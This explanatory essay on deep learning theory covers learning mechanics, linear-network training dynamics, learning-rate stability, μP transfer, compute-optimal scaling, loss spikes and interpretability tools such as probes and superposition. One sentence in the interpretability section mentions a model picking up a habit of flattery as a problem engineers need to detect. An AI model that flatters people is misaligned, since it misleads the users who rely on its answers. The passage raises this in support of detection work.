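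Automation could also make understanding more valuable, because the more ideas AI systems produce, the more a laboratory gains from knowing which ones not to test. In Tadepalli's model, the computing power available to test ideas limits how useful they are. If a laboratory knew from a finding about training that half of its experiments would fail, skipping them would be like doubling its research computing power, and software progress would be about 37% faster. This estimate ignores the resources needed to obtain the finding.

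AI systems that do research could also make it practical to run controlled comparisons of training with and without a particular insight. Differences in skill and experience between human teams would make the results hard to interpret. A laboratory could have the same AI system do both versions, and repeat the comparison as often as its computing budget allowed.

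## The case that learning is complex rather than hidden

Simon and colleagues argue that the obstacle to a theory of neural network learning is "not opacity, but complexity". They think it is misleading to picture a network as a black box, as people often do whether or not they think training needs more understanding. Developers choose a network's architecture, training data, loss and update rule, and they can record every weight, activation and gradient during training.

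They use "opacity" narrowly, to mean that some relevant facts are out of reach. They don't dispute that networks are opaque in the wider sense of being poorly understood, and their own introduction calls deep learning a "black-box learning method". They disagree with others mainly about how to address the problem. Researchers would need better instruments if facts were missing, but if the facts are available and too numerous and entangled to follow, researchers need to find the few quantities that matter and the equations that govern them.

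In *learning mechanics*, an interview by Imbue, the AI company that funds his research, Simon compares his position with that of neuroscientists, who can write down any model of the brain they like but can measure very little of it. A researcher in the field makes a related comparison with physics in *thoughts on learning mechanics*. Physicists found Newton's laws long before relativity, the deeper theory that reduces to them at low speeds. In deep learning, people wrote the lowest-level law, the update rule, themselves and are still looking for the laws of large-scale behaviour.

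Recording everything about a training run is harder in practice than in principle. At two bytes per weight, one copy of the largest K2 model is about 750 gigabytes, so saving a copy at each of the 450,000 steps of its main training stage would take nearly 340 petabytes. Still, the K2 Team's loss spikes are consistent with learning being complex rather than hidden, because the team had full access to the run and could only guess why the spikes came so late.

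### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". It would start from the update rule and predict coarse quantities, such as the loss, without following each weight. It would resemble the physics of gases, in which pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law even though nobody can track every molecule. They hope a mature theory would greatly reduce hyperparameter tuning, help people design datasets and give safety research a firmer basis.

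They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

1. Theorists can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly.
2. Networks often become easier to describe mathematically as their size approaches infinity, just as a roomful of gas is easier to describe than a hundred molecules.
3. Some coarse quantities follow simple empirical laws, such as the scaling laws for the loss.
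4. Theorists can separate the effects of some hyperparameters, and have shown, for instance, why doubling both the learning rate and the batch size while halving the number of steps often leaves training on nearly the same path.
5. Different networks often reach similar results, so that two image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into almost the same picture.

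Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. The scaling laws are useful, but nobody can yet calculate their exponents from the data and the architecture in realistic cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, points out that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving its cause. The similarity between networks also depends on the measure used, and researchers have not agreed on one.

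Treating a network as infinitely large can remove what people most want to explain, which is how training changes the network's features, the patterns in its activity that stand for something in the input. Theorists first studied very wide networks in which each weight barely moves during training. Together, the many tiny changes improve the output, but the features stay almost as they were at the start. Theorists call this "lazy" training. They later found that shrinking the final layer's weights further, in proportion to the width instead of its square root, makes the features change. This "rich" training is more realistic and much harder to analyse.

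The difference also appears in small networks. In one experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons lined up with those three, but when they multiplied it by 30, its weights hardly moved. The loss fell in both cases, so a falling loss did not show that the network had found the structure of the task.

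### A learning process that theory fully explains

The clearest example of what Simon and colleagues hope for comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013). In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, they worked out the whole course of training for a network whose neurons sum their inputs without then applying the usual fixed nonlinear function.

The idea is easiest to see in a network with one input and one output. A network with a single weight computes wx. Adding a second layer gives w₂w₁x, which can represent nothing new, since two multiplications in a row amount to one. But the second layer changes how the network learns. Suppose the correct multiplier is s and the loss is ½(s − w₁w₂)². If the steps are very small, gradient descent changes the weights at these rates:

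dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂)

dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂)

Each weight's speed depends on the other weight, so when both are small, both learn slowly. Let a stand for the product w₁w₂, the multiplier that the network has learned so far. By the product rule, a changes at the rate (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a). If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and w₁² and w₂² both equal a. This leaves one equation:

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

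Time here is in units of one divided by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.001 one unit is 1,000 steps. The factor (s − a) is what the network still has to learn, and the factor a is what it has learned already. Learning therefore starts slowly, speeds up as a grows, and slows down again near the target. Starting from a₀, the network reaches half of s at

t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / 2s

With a₀ = 0.001, the two-layer network gets halfway to s at about t = 1.04 for s = 4 and t = 3.45 for s = 1. A single-weight network follows da/dt = s − a and gets halfway at about t = 0.69 in both cases. So the second layer makes the network learn the stronger relationship first.

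Saxe and colleagues showed that a network with many inputs, hidden neurons and outputs can behave like many copies of this equation running in parallel. They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into components. Each component links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, and s is its strength. In data about living things, for example, a strong component might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

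For a task with one component of strength 4 and another of strength 1, both starting at 0.001, the equation gives this course of training:

| Time | Learned strength, s = 4 | Learned strength, s = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
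| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

The loss drops sharply, levels off and then drops again. Someone with the equation would know when the second drop would come, while someone who saw only the loss between times 1.5 and 2 might think that training had almost finished.

Besides linearity in the data, the exact solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, the steps are very small, the components start out without interfering with one another, and the two layers start out in balance. Saxe and colleagues relaxed the last two assumptions by training a linear network from small random weights on 32 input patterns with a tree-like structure, and its learning curves stayed close to the exact solution. A nonlinear network gave similar results on that task, though they warned that this probably depended on the problem.

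Their analysis also led to a recommendation about how to choose the starting weights. According to the formula for the halfway time, raising the starting strength a₀ from 0.001 to 0.1 would bring the halfway point for s = 1 forward from 3.45 to 1.10. It is hard to give every component a reasonable starting strength in a very deep network, because the usual random weights preserve the size of a signal on average but, after many layers, amplify a few patterns and nearly erase the others. Saxe and colleagues proposed starting with random orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths and angles. When they trained deep linear networks to recognise handwritten digits, the number of steps grew with depth under the usual weights but not under the orthogonal ones. The difference was modest at about six layers, which was typical of large applications then.

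### What real networks add

Real networks violate all these assumptions, and the missing nonlinearity matters most. A common nonlinear function, the ReLU, replaces any negative sum with zero, so each neuron is active for some inputs and outputs zero for others. Which inputs activate it changes as its weights change, so the data no longer split into a fixed set of components that grow independently. Saxe and colleagues thought their solutions might describe some nonlinear networks early in training, while small weights keep them almost linear, but did not expect them to remain accurate afterwards. Real training also uses correlated inputs, steps of a noticeable size, random batches and more complex update rules such as Adam.

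Theorists' other main solvable model, the lazy network, can learn nonlinear functions of the data, but its features don't change. The deep linear network has realistic interactions between layers but can learn only linear functions. The first of ten open problems listed by Simon and colleagues is to find a model that combines the two at some level of generality. Simon told Imbue that even the simplest kind of ordinary network is too complicated to follow mathematically from start to finish. Partial extensions exist, such as *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), which studies ReLU networks by building on modules made from linear ones.

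Another approach is to look for simplicity in the record of a real training run. Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, compared successive snapshots of a network's weights and extracted directions along which many weights had moved together. In small networks that learned to reproduce a sine curve, ten directions (out of 193 in the middle-sized network) accounted for almost all of the change in output over the first 20,000 passes through the data, with an R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect. This approximation became less accurate later in training. In a small language task, blocking the leading directions during training made the network less accurate on new examples, while blocking other, comparable directions did not.

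This is encouraging for anyone who thinks the complexity conceals something simpler, but Honarvar can calculate the directions only from the complete record of a run. Saxe and colleagues needed only the data and the starting weights, so a developer could use their formula before training to predict what would happen. Knowing this in advance is much more useful for making training cheaper.

### Physics and biology

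Even a complete learning mechanics would leave much of a network unexplained. It might predict when the loss will drop without showing that the network has just learned to tell birds from fish. Simon and colleagues leave that work to mechanistic interpretability, which looks for features and circuits inside a network. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and personality to psychology. Simon told Imbue that quantum physics alone will hardly explain how people think, but that explaining why neurons fire requires atomic physics.

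They expect each field to help the other. Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, that it sits in an identifiable part of the network, and that only a few features are active at once. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold. If one fails in some networks, a tool built on it could produce tidy features that the network does not use. Theory might also explain why a circuit forms, the gap Biderman and colleagues complain about. Developmental interpretability, which applies singular learning theory to the stages of training, already pursues this question.

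Interpretability, in turn, gives theorists specific findings to explain. For example, researchers found that networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, represent the numbers with waves of different frequencies. Kunin and Simon later studied networks that start with almost all their weights near zero and, like the linear network, learn in a series of plateaus and drops. They proved that in modular arithmetic this process produces the waves.

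Learning mechanics could help with the cost and stability of training, because the coarse quantities it studies directly affect both. Whether a model has learned what its makers intended usually depends on content, such as which prejudice or habit it has picked up. To address that, researchers using a theory of coarse quantities would need interpretability or ordinary testing to find out what to look for.

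### Small theories and large models

Simon and colleagues answer several objections to their programme. The most serious is that the networks theorists understand are much simpler than large language models, so a theory of them may never apply to those models. They concede that extending the theory to language models will take considerable time, but reply that "local theories" of small parts of the learning process are already useful. As examples, they cite scaling laws, rules for setting hyperparameters, methods of data attribution and some newer training algorithms.

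The reply is reasonable, but its claim is narrower than the one in the paper's title. It also counts scaling laws as theory, although researchers found them by measurement and cannot yet derive them. A critic on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, raises a similar objection in *quick paper review*. The critic thinks that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts people already knew, and that its one notable practical success, transferring hyperparameters from small models to large ones, could have come from experiments or simple toy models. The critic and Simon give second-hand accounts of how useful the theory has been in practice. Engineers told the critic that the academic theories had not helped them with language models, while Simon told Imbue that the transfer method was heavily used around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

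The point about toy models is weaker than it looks. In the discussion under *quick paper review*, the critic says that a simple model of multi-layered linear networks gives much of the hyperparameter result. But Simon and colleagues' first example of learning mechanics is a multi-layered linear network. If such a model is enough, that counts against elaborate mathematics and in favour of the simple theory Rahimi asked for.

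A commenter there concludes instead from theory's weak connection to the largest models that the important complexity must lie in the data. The critic answers that the learner matters too, since a rock learns nothing from any dataset. Simon and colleagues want theories of both the data and the learner. The linear network illustrates why the data make theory difficult. Its equation takes the strengths s as given, and anyone can compute them for that task from the correlations between inputs and outputs, but nobody knows which statistics would fill the same role for language.

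Simon and colleagues also consider the objection that AI will work out the theory before people do. In April 2026, they wrote that breakthroughs were more likely to come from human experts working with AI than from AI alone. That looks less certain now. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of a set of unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. If AI can do the same for learning mechanics, people may play a smaller part in building the theory. The theory would also be cheaper to develop, and so more likely to save more than it costs.

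### Where the three positions part

All three sides agree that developers understand little of what their networks learn, and that training works well enough to produce very capable models. They disagree about how valuable more understanding would be, which depends on several questions that evidence can help answer.

Simon and colleagues think theory has already improved training in a few areas, while LeCun's examples suggest that theory usually comes after the invention.

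McGrath's plan to correct training as it happens requires interpretability tools to reveal the mechanisms a network really uses. If a network's contents are as irredeemably complex as Sutton believes the contents of minds are, the tools may give developers a simple but wrong explanation. Simon and colleagues are more hopeful, but they think the tools still lack a mathematical foundation.

It is also unclear how much developers need to know about changes that the loss doesn't show. In the linear network, the weaker component more than doubled in strength between times 1.5 and 2, while the loss barely moved. Someone who trusts trial and error could accept this and still argue that developers need only test a model for the abilities and flaws they care about.

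Even where hidden changes matter, acting on them is useful only if it works better than simpler methods, such as removing bad examples from the data or training a little longer. If filtering the dataset gives the same result, a developer has no practical need to know which features the bad examples would have created.

Finally, people might avoid much of the problem by building networks that are readable from the start. If such networks trained as well as ordinary ones, opacity would be an avoidable defect of current designs. But if they needed far more computing power to reach the same ability, people would have to accept some opacity to train efficiently.

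## Whether theory of optimisation has made training cheaper and steadier

Optimisation, the study of how to lower the loss, is a good place to check whether theory improves training or only explains it afterwards, because its results directly affect how much a training run costs and whether it fails. Four problems have a long enough record to compare the waste from not understanding them with the savings from understanding them: choosing the step size, carrying settings from small networks to large ones, dividing a budget between model size and data, and avoiding loss spikes.

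### Step size

The one-weight network that learns to multiply by three has a simple limit on its learning rate. With an input of 2, its gradient is 4(w − 3). The 4 is the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the weight moves. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error, w − 3, by the same factor:

new error = (1 − 4η) × old error

The error shrinks only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, so η has to stay below 2/4 = 0.5. Starting from w = 1, a rate just under the limit and a rate just over it give these errors:

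| Step | η = 0.4 (factor −0.6) | η = 0.6 (factor −1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | −0.72 | −3.92 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 5.49 |
| 4 | −0.26 | −7.68 |

In a large network, the curvature of the loss differs from one direction to another, and the greatest curvature, called the sharpness, limits the learning rate. If a loss has a curvature of 20 in one direction and 1 in another, a learning rate of 0.09 works, but 0.11 makes the weights diverge along the sharper direction. Textbooks therefore advise keeping the rate below 2/sharpness, and ideally at 1/sharpness. In the one-weight network, the ideal rate is 0.25, which reaches the answer in a single step.

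In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured the sharpness while training networks by full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from all the examples. The sharpness kept rising until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer stretches, although the textbook calculation implied that the weights should diverge. When the researchers cut the learning rate partway through a run, the sharpness started rising again, towards the new, higher limit.

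Following textbook advice would have made training much slower. In one image network trained with tiny steps, the sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. A learning rate low enough to stay stable throughout would have needed at least 16,622 steps, whereas a rate of 0.16 finished training in 329, about 50 times faster. Resetting the rate to 1/sharpness at every step also did worse than leaving it fixed at its initial value. Practitioners had avoided this slowdown by trying large learning rates and keeping the ones that worked.

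A later paper explains why the weights don't diverge. A simple example is a valley where the loss is ½yx², x is the distance from the valley floor, and y is both the position along the valley and the curvature across it. The gradient with respect to y is ½x², so every step lowers y by η × ½x² and moves the weights to a flatter part of the valley. When the sharpness passes 2/η, the swings in x grow and lower y faster, until the sharpness drops below 2/η and the swings shrink.

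Swings to the left and right cancel over time, but x² is never negative, so the push towards flatter ground remains. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen, Damian and colleagues used this to replace the jagged path of gradient descent with a smooth one:

rate of change of the weights = −η × (gradient of the loss + ½σ² × gradient of the sharpness)

The second term penalises curvature, and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. σ² is zero while the sharpness is below 2/η. At that limit, it takes the one value that stops the sharpness from rising further. In small image and sequence networks, the equation closely predicted the smoothed loss and the path of the weights. In this equation, the learning rate sets both the speed of training and the ceiling on sharpness, which is lower at higher rates.

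The paper describes the equation as a theoretical tool, not a practical way to train. Solving it takes too much computation for large networks. It does not yet cover random batches or momentum, and it becomes less accurate at high learning rates. Its most useful result so far may concern RMSProp, a close relative of Adam. RMSProp adapts its steps to the curvature, but it also moves towards flatter regions where it can take larger steps. When the researchers removed this tendency from the equation, progress slowed. Designers of new training algorithms could therefore aim to move towards flatter regions too.

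Two groups have since looked for the edge of stability in language models, which train on random batches with more complex update rules. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026), Cai, Huang and colleagues took checkpoints from models with up to 787 million weights and replaced the true loss with a quadratic approximation, the bowl-shaped surface that the textbook rule assumes. They first corrected for directions of negative curvature, which make the approximation diverge at any learning rate. In one example, the corrected approximation was stable at the run's learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate, so the run was close to its limit, although real training did not diverge at the higher rate. Runs were no longer close to the limit when the learning rate was low enough or the batches small enough.

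Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, disagree about small batches. They varied both the batch size and the learning rate in a model with 150 million weights, and concluded that training on small batches also has an edge, set by the randomness of the batches. They also measured how long a quadratic approximation stays useful. With 64 sequences per batch, an approximation made halfway through training failed almost immediately, while one made at the 90% mark predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for most of the remaining run. Developers would gain more from early forecasts, when they still have most of their budget left.

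So for step size, theory has mostly explained a success that trial and error had already delivered.

### Tuning a small network for a large one

Developers still need to choose a learning rate for networks they can afford to train only once. Tuning a small network and copying its settings to a large one often fails. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, widened a simple image network from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer and found that the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten. At the small network's best rate, the large one performed very badly or diverged.

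A network with one input x, one output and n hidden neurons shows the cause. Its output is the sum of uᵢvᵢx over all the neurons, where uᵢ is a neuron's incoming weight and vᵢ its outgoing weight. Suppose each uᵢ is about 1 in size. The gradient for vᵢ is proportional to uᵢ, so a training step changes vᵢ by θuᵢ, where θ depends on the error and the learning rate. The output then changes by

θ × (u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²) × x ≈ θ × n × x

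The output changes by about 100θx with 100 neurons and by about 10,000θx with 10,000. Dividing every learning rate by n would stop this growth, but other layers would then hardly learn, including a language model's word embeddings (the weights that represent individual tokens).

The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, scales each layer separately. In this example, the outgoing weights start out smaller and get a learning rate proportional to 1/n, while the incoming weights get a rate proportional to n. A step then has about the same effect at any width. For the hidden layers of a large network trained with Adam, μP divides the learning rate by the increase in width, so a network four times as wide gets a quarter of the rate. Yang and Hu derived μP from infinitely wide networks by looking for a scaling under which features keep changing.

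Yang, Hu and colleagues tested it on three kinds of language model:

| Large model | Small model used for tuning | Cost of tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 40 million weights | 4 million weights | Same as five trials of the large model | Median translation score 35.33, against 35.00 for tuning the large model directly |
| BERT-large, 350 million weights | 13 million weights | About one pretraining run | Test loss 1.683, against 1.731 with published settings |
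| GPT-3, 6.7 billion weights | 40 million weights | 7% of one pretraining run | Validation loss 1.98, against 2.03 with the original settings |

In the first two cases, training diverged when the researchers copied the small model's settings without μP. Some of the improvement in the GPT-3 case may have nothing to do with the tuning, because the two runs differed in other ways. The comparison run mistakenly used a different form of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. The μP run also diverged frequently until the team switched to more precise arithmetic, which the comparison run did not use.

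*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several openly documented language models that use variants of μP. It also cites signs that companies that disclose less use similar methods. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest μP.

One estimate of the saving comes from a recent model by the Korean company Kakao. The model has 155 billion weights but uses only 17 billion for any one token (a mixture-of-experts design). Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, searched for its learning rate with five small runs that together took 64.8 zettaFLOPs (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ calculations). Without μP, they would also have had to search across model sizes, which would have taken another 240.3 zettaFLOPs. The final run took about 98 times as much computation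 as the five small runs, so μP saved computation equal to slightly under 4% of the final run. The benefit would be larger if the search would have picked a worse learning rate.

Theory supplied only half of that recipe. Longer runs need lower learning rates, but μP does not determine how much lower, so Kim and colleagues fitted a line to their small runs and extended it to 10 trillion tokens. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) instead gives a cube-root rule, by which a run eight times as long needs half the learning rate. In *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026), settings from a model that used 38 million weights per token and trained on a billion tokens also gave stable training on longer runs.

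Transferring settings between models of different depths took longer to solve. Yang and colleagues had argued in earlier work that settings could not truly transfer this way. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running total. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, got settings to transfer from 2 layers to 128 by scaling each addition down in proportion to the number of layers and adjusting several other settings to match. At 1.9 billion weights, their method needed 11.8% less computation than μP for a model of the best shape, and 34.4% less for an unusually deep one with 179 layers.

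Dey and colleagues also found that poor tuning had distorted earlier comparisons of model shapes. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that the best width was about 100 times the number of layers, and many developers adopted that ratio. But the deeper models in such comparisons had learning rates that did not suit them. With properly scaled settings, even a ratio of 10 was close to optimal. Using the old ratio may not have wasted much, since a wide range of shapes does nearly as well, but developers who kept to it passed over designs that might have suited some hardware better.

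Some evidence conflicts with the theory behind μP, however. Kosson and colleagues studied how μP interacts with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Eventually the shrinking balances the growth from updates, and the size of an update relative to the weights settles at a level proportional to √(η × λ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. For a network four times as wide, μP divides η by four, so relative updates should be half as large. In practice, learning rates transferred well across widths only when developers also multiplied λ by four, which keeps relative updates the same size at every width.

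μP rests on the assumption that updates line up with a layer's inputs much better than the existing weights do, and that the gap grows with width. Kosson and colleagues measured this in language models and found that it held only briefly at the start of training. After that, μP's scaling was wrong and weight decay corrected it. They could get most of the benefit of μP by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of a run. μP is therefore useful, like batch normalisation, but the explanation for why it works is doubtful. Simon and colleagues also note that the theory is for infinite width and does not fully explain how well transfer works at the widths people use.

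Still, the method came out of mathematics, and trial and error might not have found it soon. An engineer would have had to guess that each type of layer needs its own scaling, when the usual practice was to set one learning rate for the whole network. Of the four problems, this one offers the strongest case that theory has made training cheaper.

### Dividing a budget between model size and data

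Training takes roughly six calculations per weight per token, so a fixed computing budget allows either a large model trained on few tokens or a smaller model trained on more. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted scaling laws to many small language models and concluded that most of any extra computation should go into making the model larger. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the computation should use about 5.5 times as many weights but only 1.8 times as many tokens.

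Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed two years later in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they concluded that weights and tokens should grow at the same rate, about 3.2 times each for ten times the computation. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used about as much computation, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 60% for Gopher. It was also cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size.

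One of their fitted formulas gives an idea of what the older recipe cost. For N weights and D tokens, it predicts

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. It also implies that a model with 35 billion weights, trained on 700 billion tokens, would have matched Gopher with about 30% of the computation. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI later found errors in this fit, and their corrected version in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) puts the figure at about half. On either estimate, dividing the budget poorly between weights and tokens wasted about half or more of Gopher's computation. As a share of the run, that is more than ten times what μP saved at Kakao.

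Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the way Kaplan and colleagues lowered the learning rate during training, which did not suit runs of different lengths, but this turned out to be a minor factor. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result, then removed the discrepancy by counting the computation in the last layer, shortening the initial period of rising learning rates for small models, and tuning the training algorithm separately at each size. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), traced much of the gap to the weights that Kaplan and colleagues had left out of their count, mainly the embeddings, which make up a large share of a small model but a tiny share of a large one.

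All these flaws distorted the results for small models more than for large ones, which tilted the curve. Two of Porian and colleagues' three corrections concern settings that should change with model size, the same problem that μP addresses. A curve through badly tuned small models can fit its points closely and still lead to bad choices for a model a thousand times larger.

Whether such a curve counts as understanding depends on what a developer needs from it. Biderman and colleagues note that laboratories use predicted losses to plan runs and to catch problems early, when the actual loss drifts from the prediction. A good curve is enough for both jobs. But developers can't tell from the curve when conditions have changed so much that it no longer applies. In 2020 they had no theory by which to judge that the exponents looked wrong, and they still have none. Researchers have proposed explanations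 of the exponents based on the structure of the data, but Simon and colleagues report that the exponents may also depend on the architecture and the training algorithm.

The correction came from more careful measurement, with little help from theory, and it saved a lot of compute. The advice is also narrower than developers now need, because it minimises only the compute used in training, at about 20 tokens per weight. Developers who expect heavy use have a reason to train a smaller model for longer, since each answer then takes less compute. Kakao's 10 trillion tokens come to about 65 per weight.

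### Loss spikes

Google saw about 20 loss spikes while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights. Each time, engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not recur (Chowdhery et al., *PaLM*, 2022). When they trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, there was no spike, so the spikes apparently depended on the combination of particular data and a particular state of the weights.

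The team never found out what that state was, but not knowing wasted little of the training run. Twenty restarts of 100 steps each add up to 2,000 steps, less than 1% of a run of about 255,000, although engineers also lost the steps between each spike and their decision to restart.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, took another approach with Kimi K2 (2025), a model with a trillion weights that is unrelated to the K2 Team's models. It wanted to use Muon, a training algorithm that reaches a given loss with less data than Adam. In a smaller test model, however, Muon pushed attention scores above 1,000, and training became unstable. To calculate a score, the model multiplies a list of numbers for the current token, called a query, by a matching list for an earlier token, called a key, and adds up the results. It then turns the scores into shares of attention. A token whose score is 1 higher than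 another's gets 2.7 times as large a share, and one whose score is 10 higher gets a share about 22,000 times as large.

To fix this, the company checked the largest score in each attention head (one of the parallel units that do the comparing) after every step. If the score exceeded 100, the program shrank the weights that produce the queries and keys. For a score of 400, it multiplied both sets of weights by ½, which brought the score back to 100. According to the company's report, *Kimi K2*, the full model then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

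No one trained a second trillion-weight model without the clipping, so the number of spikes it prevented is unknown. Its main benefit may be making Muon safe to use at that size. If a more efficient algorithm cuts the data needed by even 10%, it saves far more than avoiding PaLM's restarts would have.

The diagnosis came from a measurement inside the network, but theorists had already pointed to the same quantity. Yang, Hu and colleagues showed in 2022 that under standard scaling, attention scores after a single training step grow without limit as the network gets wider. They recommended dividing the scores by the query's dimension instead of by its square root. This controls how the scores depend on width, but doesn't necessarily stop them from growing over a long run. Their own GPT-3 run followed the recommendation and still diverged often until they changed the arithmetic used in training.

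In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the growth of attention scores in small models by raising the learning rate. This let researchers study the problem and compare remedies without paying for a large run.

By 2026, developers had better defences against known causes of spikes but still depended on restarts when spikes had other causes. Kim and colleagues report stable training for Kakao's model, which also used Muon, but the K2 Team was still relying on rollbacks that year. Cai and colleagues found that models leave the edge of stability once the learning rate has fallen far enough, which loosely fits the K2 Team's suspicion about its high learning rate. But their models were hundreds of times smaller, and they were not studying spikes. The curvature-penalised equation does not help here either, because very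 large spikes can make real training depart from the path it predicts.

### Where the gains came from

The four problems divide the credit in different ways:

| Problem | Theory | Measuring internals | Trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | Explained why large steps work | Revealed the edge of stability | Found the large steps |
| Transfer of settings | Supplied the rules for width and depth | Showed that μP's assumption soon fails | Showed which form of weight decay to use, and how to adjust for longer runs |
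| Size against data | Very little | Not needed | Fitted the curves, and later corrected them |
| Loss spikes | Warned that attention scores grow with width | Identified the growth during training and led to clipping | Supplied restarts and the threshold of 100 |

"Trial and error" here ranges from guesses, such as skipping a few hundred batches in the hope that a spike won't return, to planned experiments of the kind Rahimi had asked for, such as Hoffmann and colleagues' training of 400 models. That experiment produced the largest saving. Across the four problems, careful measurement has a better record than either guesswork or mathematics alone.

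Theory is most useful where experiments are too expensive to repeat at full size. A rule for extrapolating from small networks to large ones is valuable there even if its derivation is flawed. Theory has also made some comparisons between model sizes more trustworthy by helping researchers choose suitable settings for each model, without which such comparisons mean little.

The internal measurements that helped were very simple. Sharpness is a single number for a whole network, and the largest attention score is one for each head. Neither shows what the network has learned, and an engineer can clip the attention score without knowing which words the head compares or why.

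## How well interpretability tools show what a network has learned

Engineers have to find a prejudice or a habit of flattery in a model before they can remove it, and finding it takes more than a measurement like sharpness. McGrath's plan to correct models during training relies on interpretability tools to find such problems. If a tool is wrong, a developer who trusts it may throw away good data or train against a problem that doesn't exist.

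### Features, circuits and probes

A feature is a pattern in a network's activity that stands for something. The simplest kind is a single neuron, such as one in an image network that becomes active when the picture contains a wheel. A feature can also be a direction, which is a particular mixture of many neurons' activations.

A circuit connects several features to carry out a computation. An image network might recognise cars, for example, by combining features for windows, car bodies and wheels. To check a proposed circuit, researchers switch off some of its parts, or replace their activations with those from another picture, and see whether the output changes as expected.

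A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from the network's activations. To build one that detects hostile reviews, researchers run hostile and friendly reviews through the network, record the activations a₁, a₂ and so on, and fit one weight to each:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as whether a text is hostile, from a network's activations. Probes take little compute and are often accurate, but researchers have to choose the property in advance. Probes also detect information that the network may never use. Ravichander and colleagues showed this in 2021 by training language models on tasks for which a grammatical property, such as tense, was irrelevant. Probes could still predict the property from the models' activations.

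### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers also want to find features that nobody thought to look for. Interpreting neurons one by one seemed hopeless for a long time because many respond to apparently unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. For instance, two neurons can hold three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's two numbers, adds the results and replaces any negative total with zero.

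| Active features | Activations of the two neurons | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arrangement works perfectly when one feature is active at a time and fails when all three are. It therefore suits features that rarely occur together, which is true of most things in the world. But the first neuron helps represent all three features, so anyone who studied it alone would find their signals mixed together.

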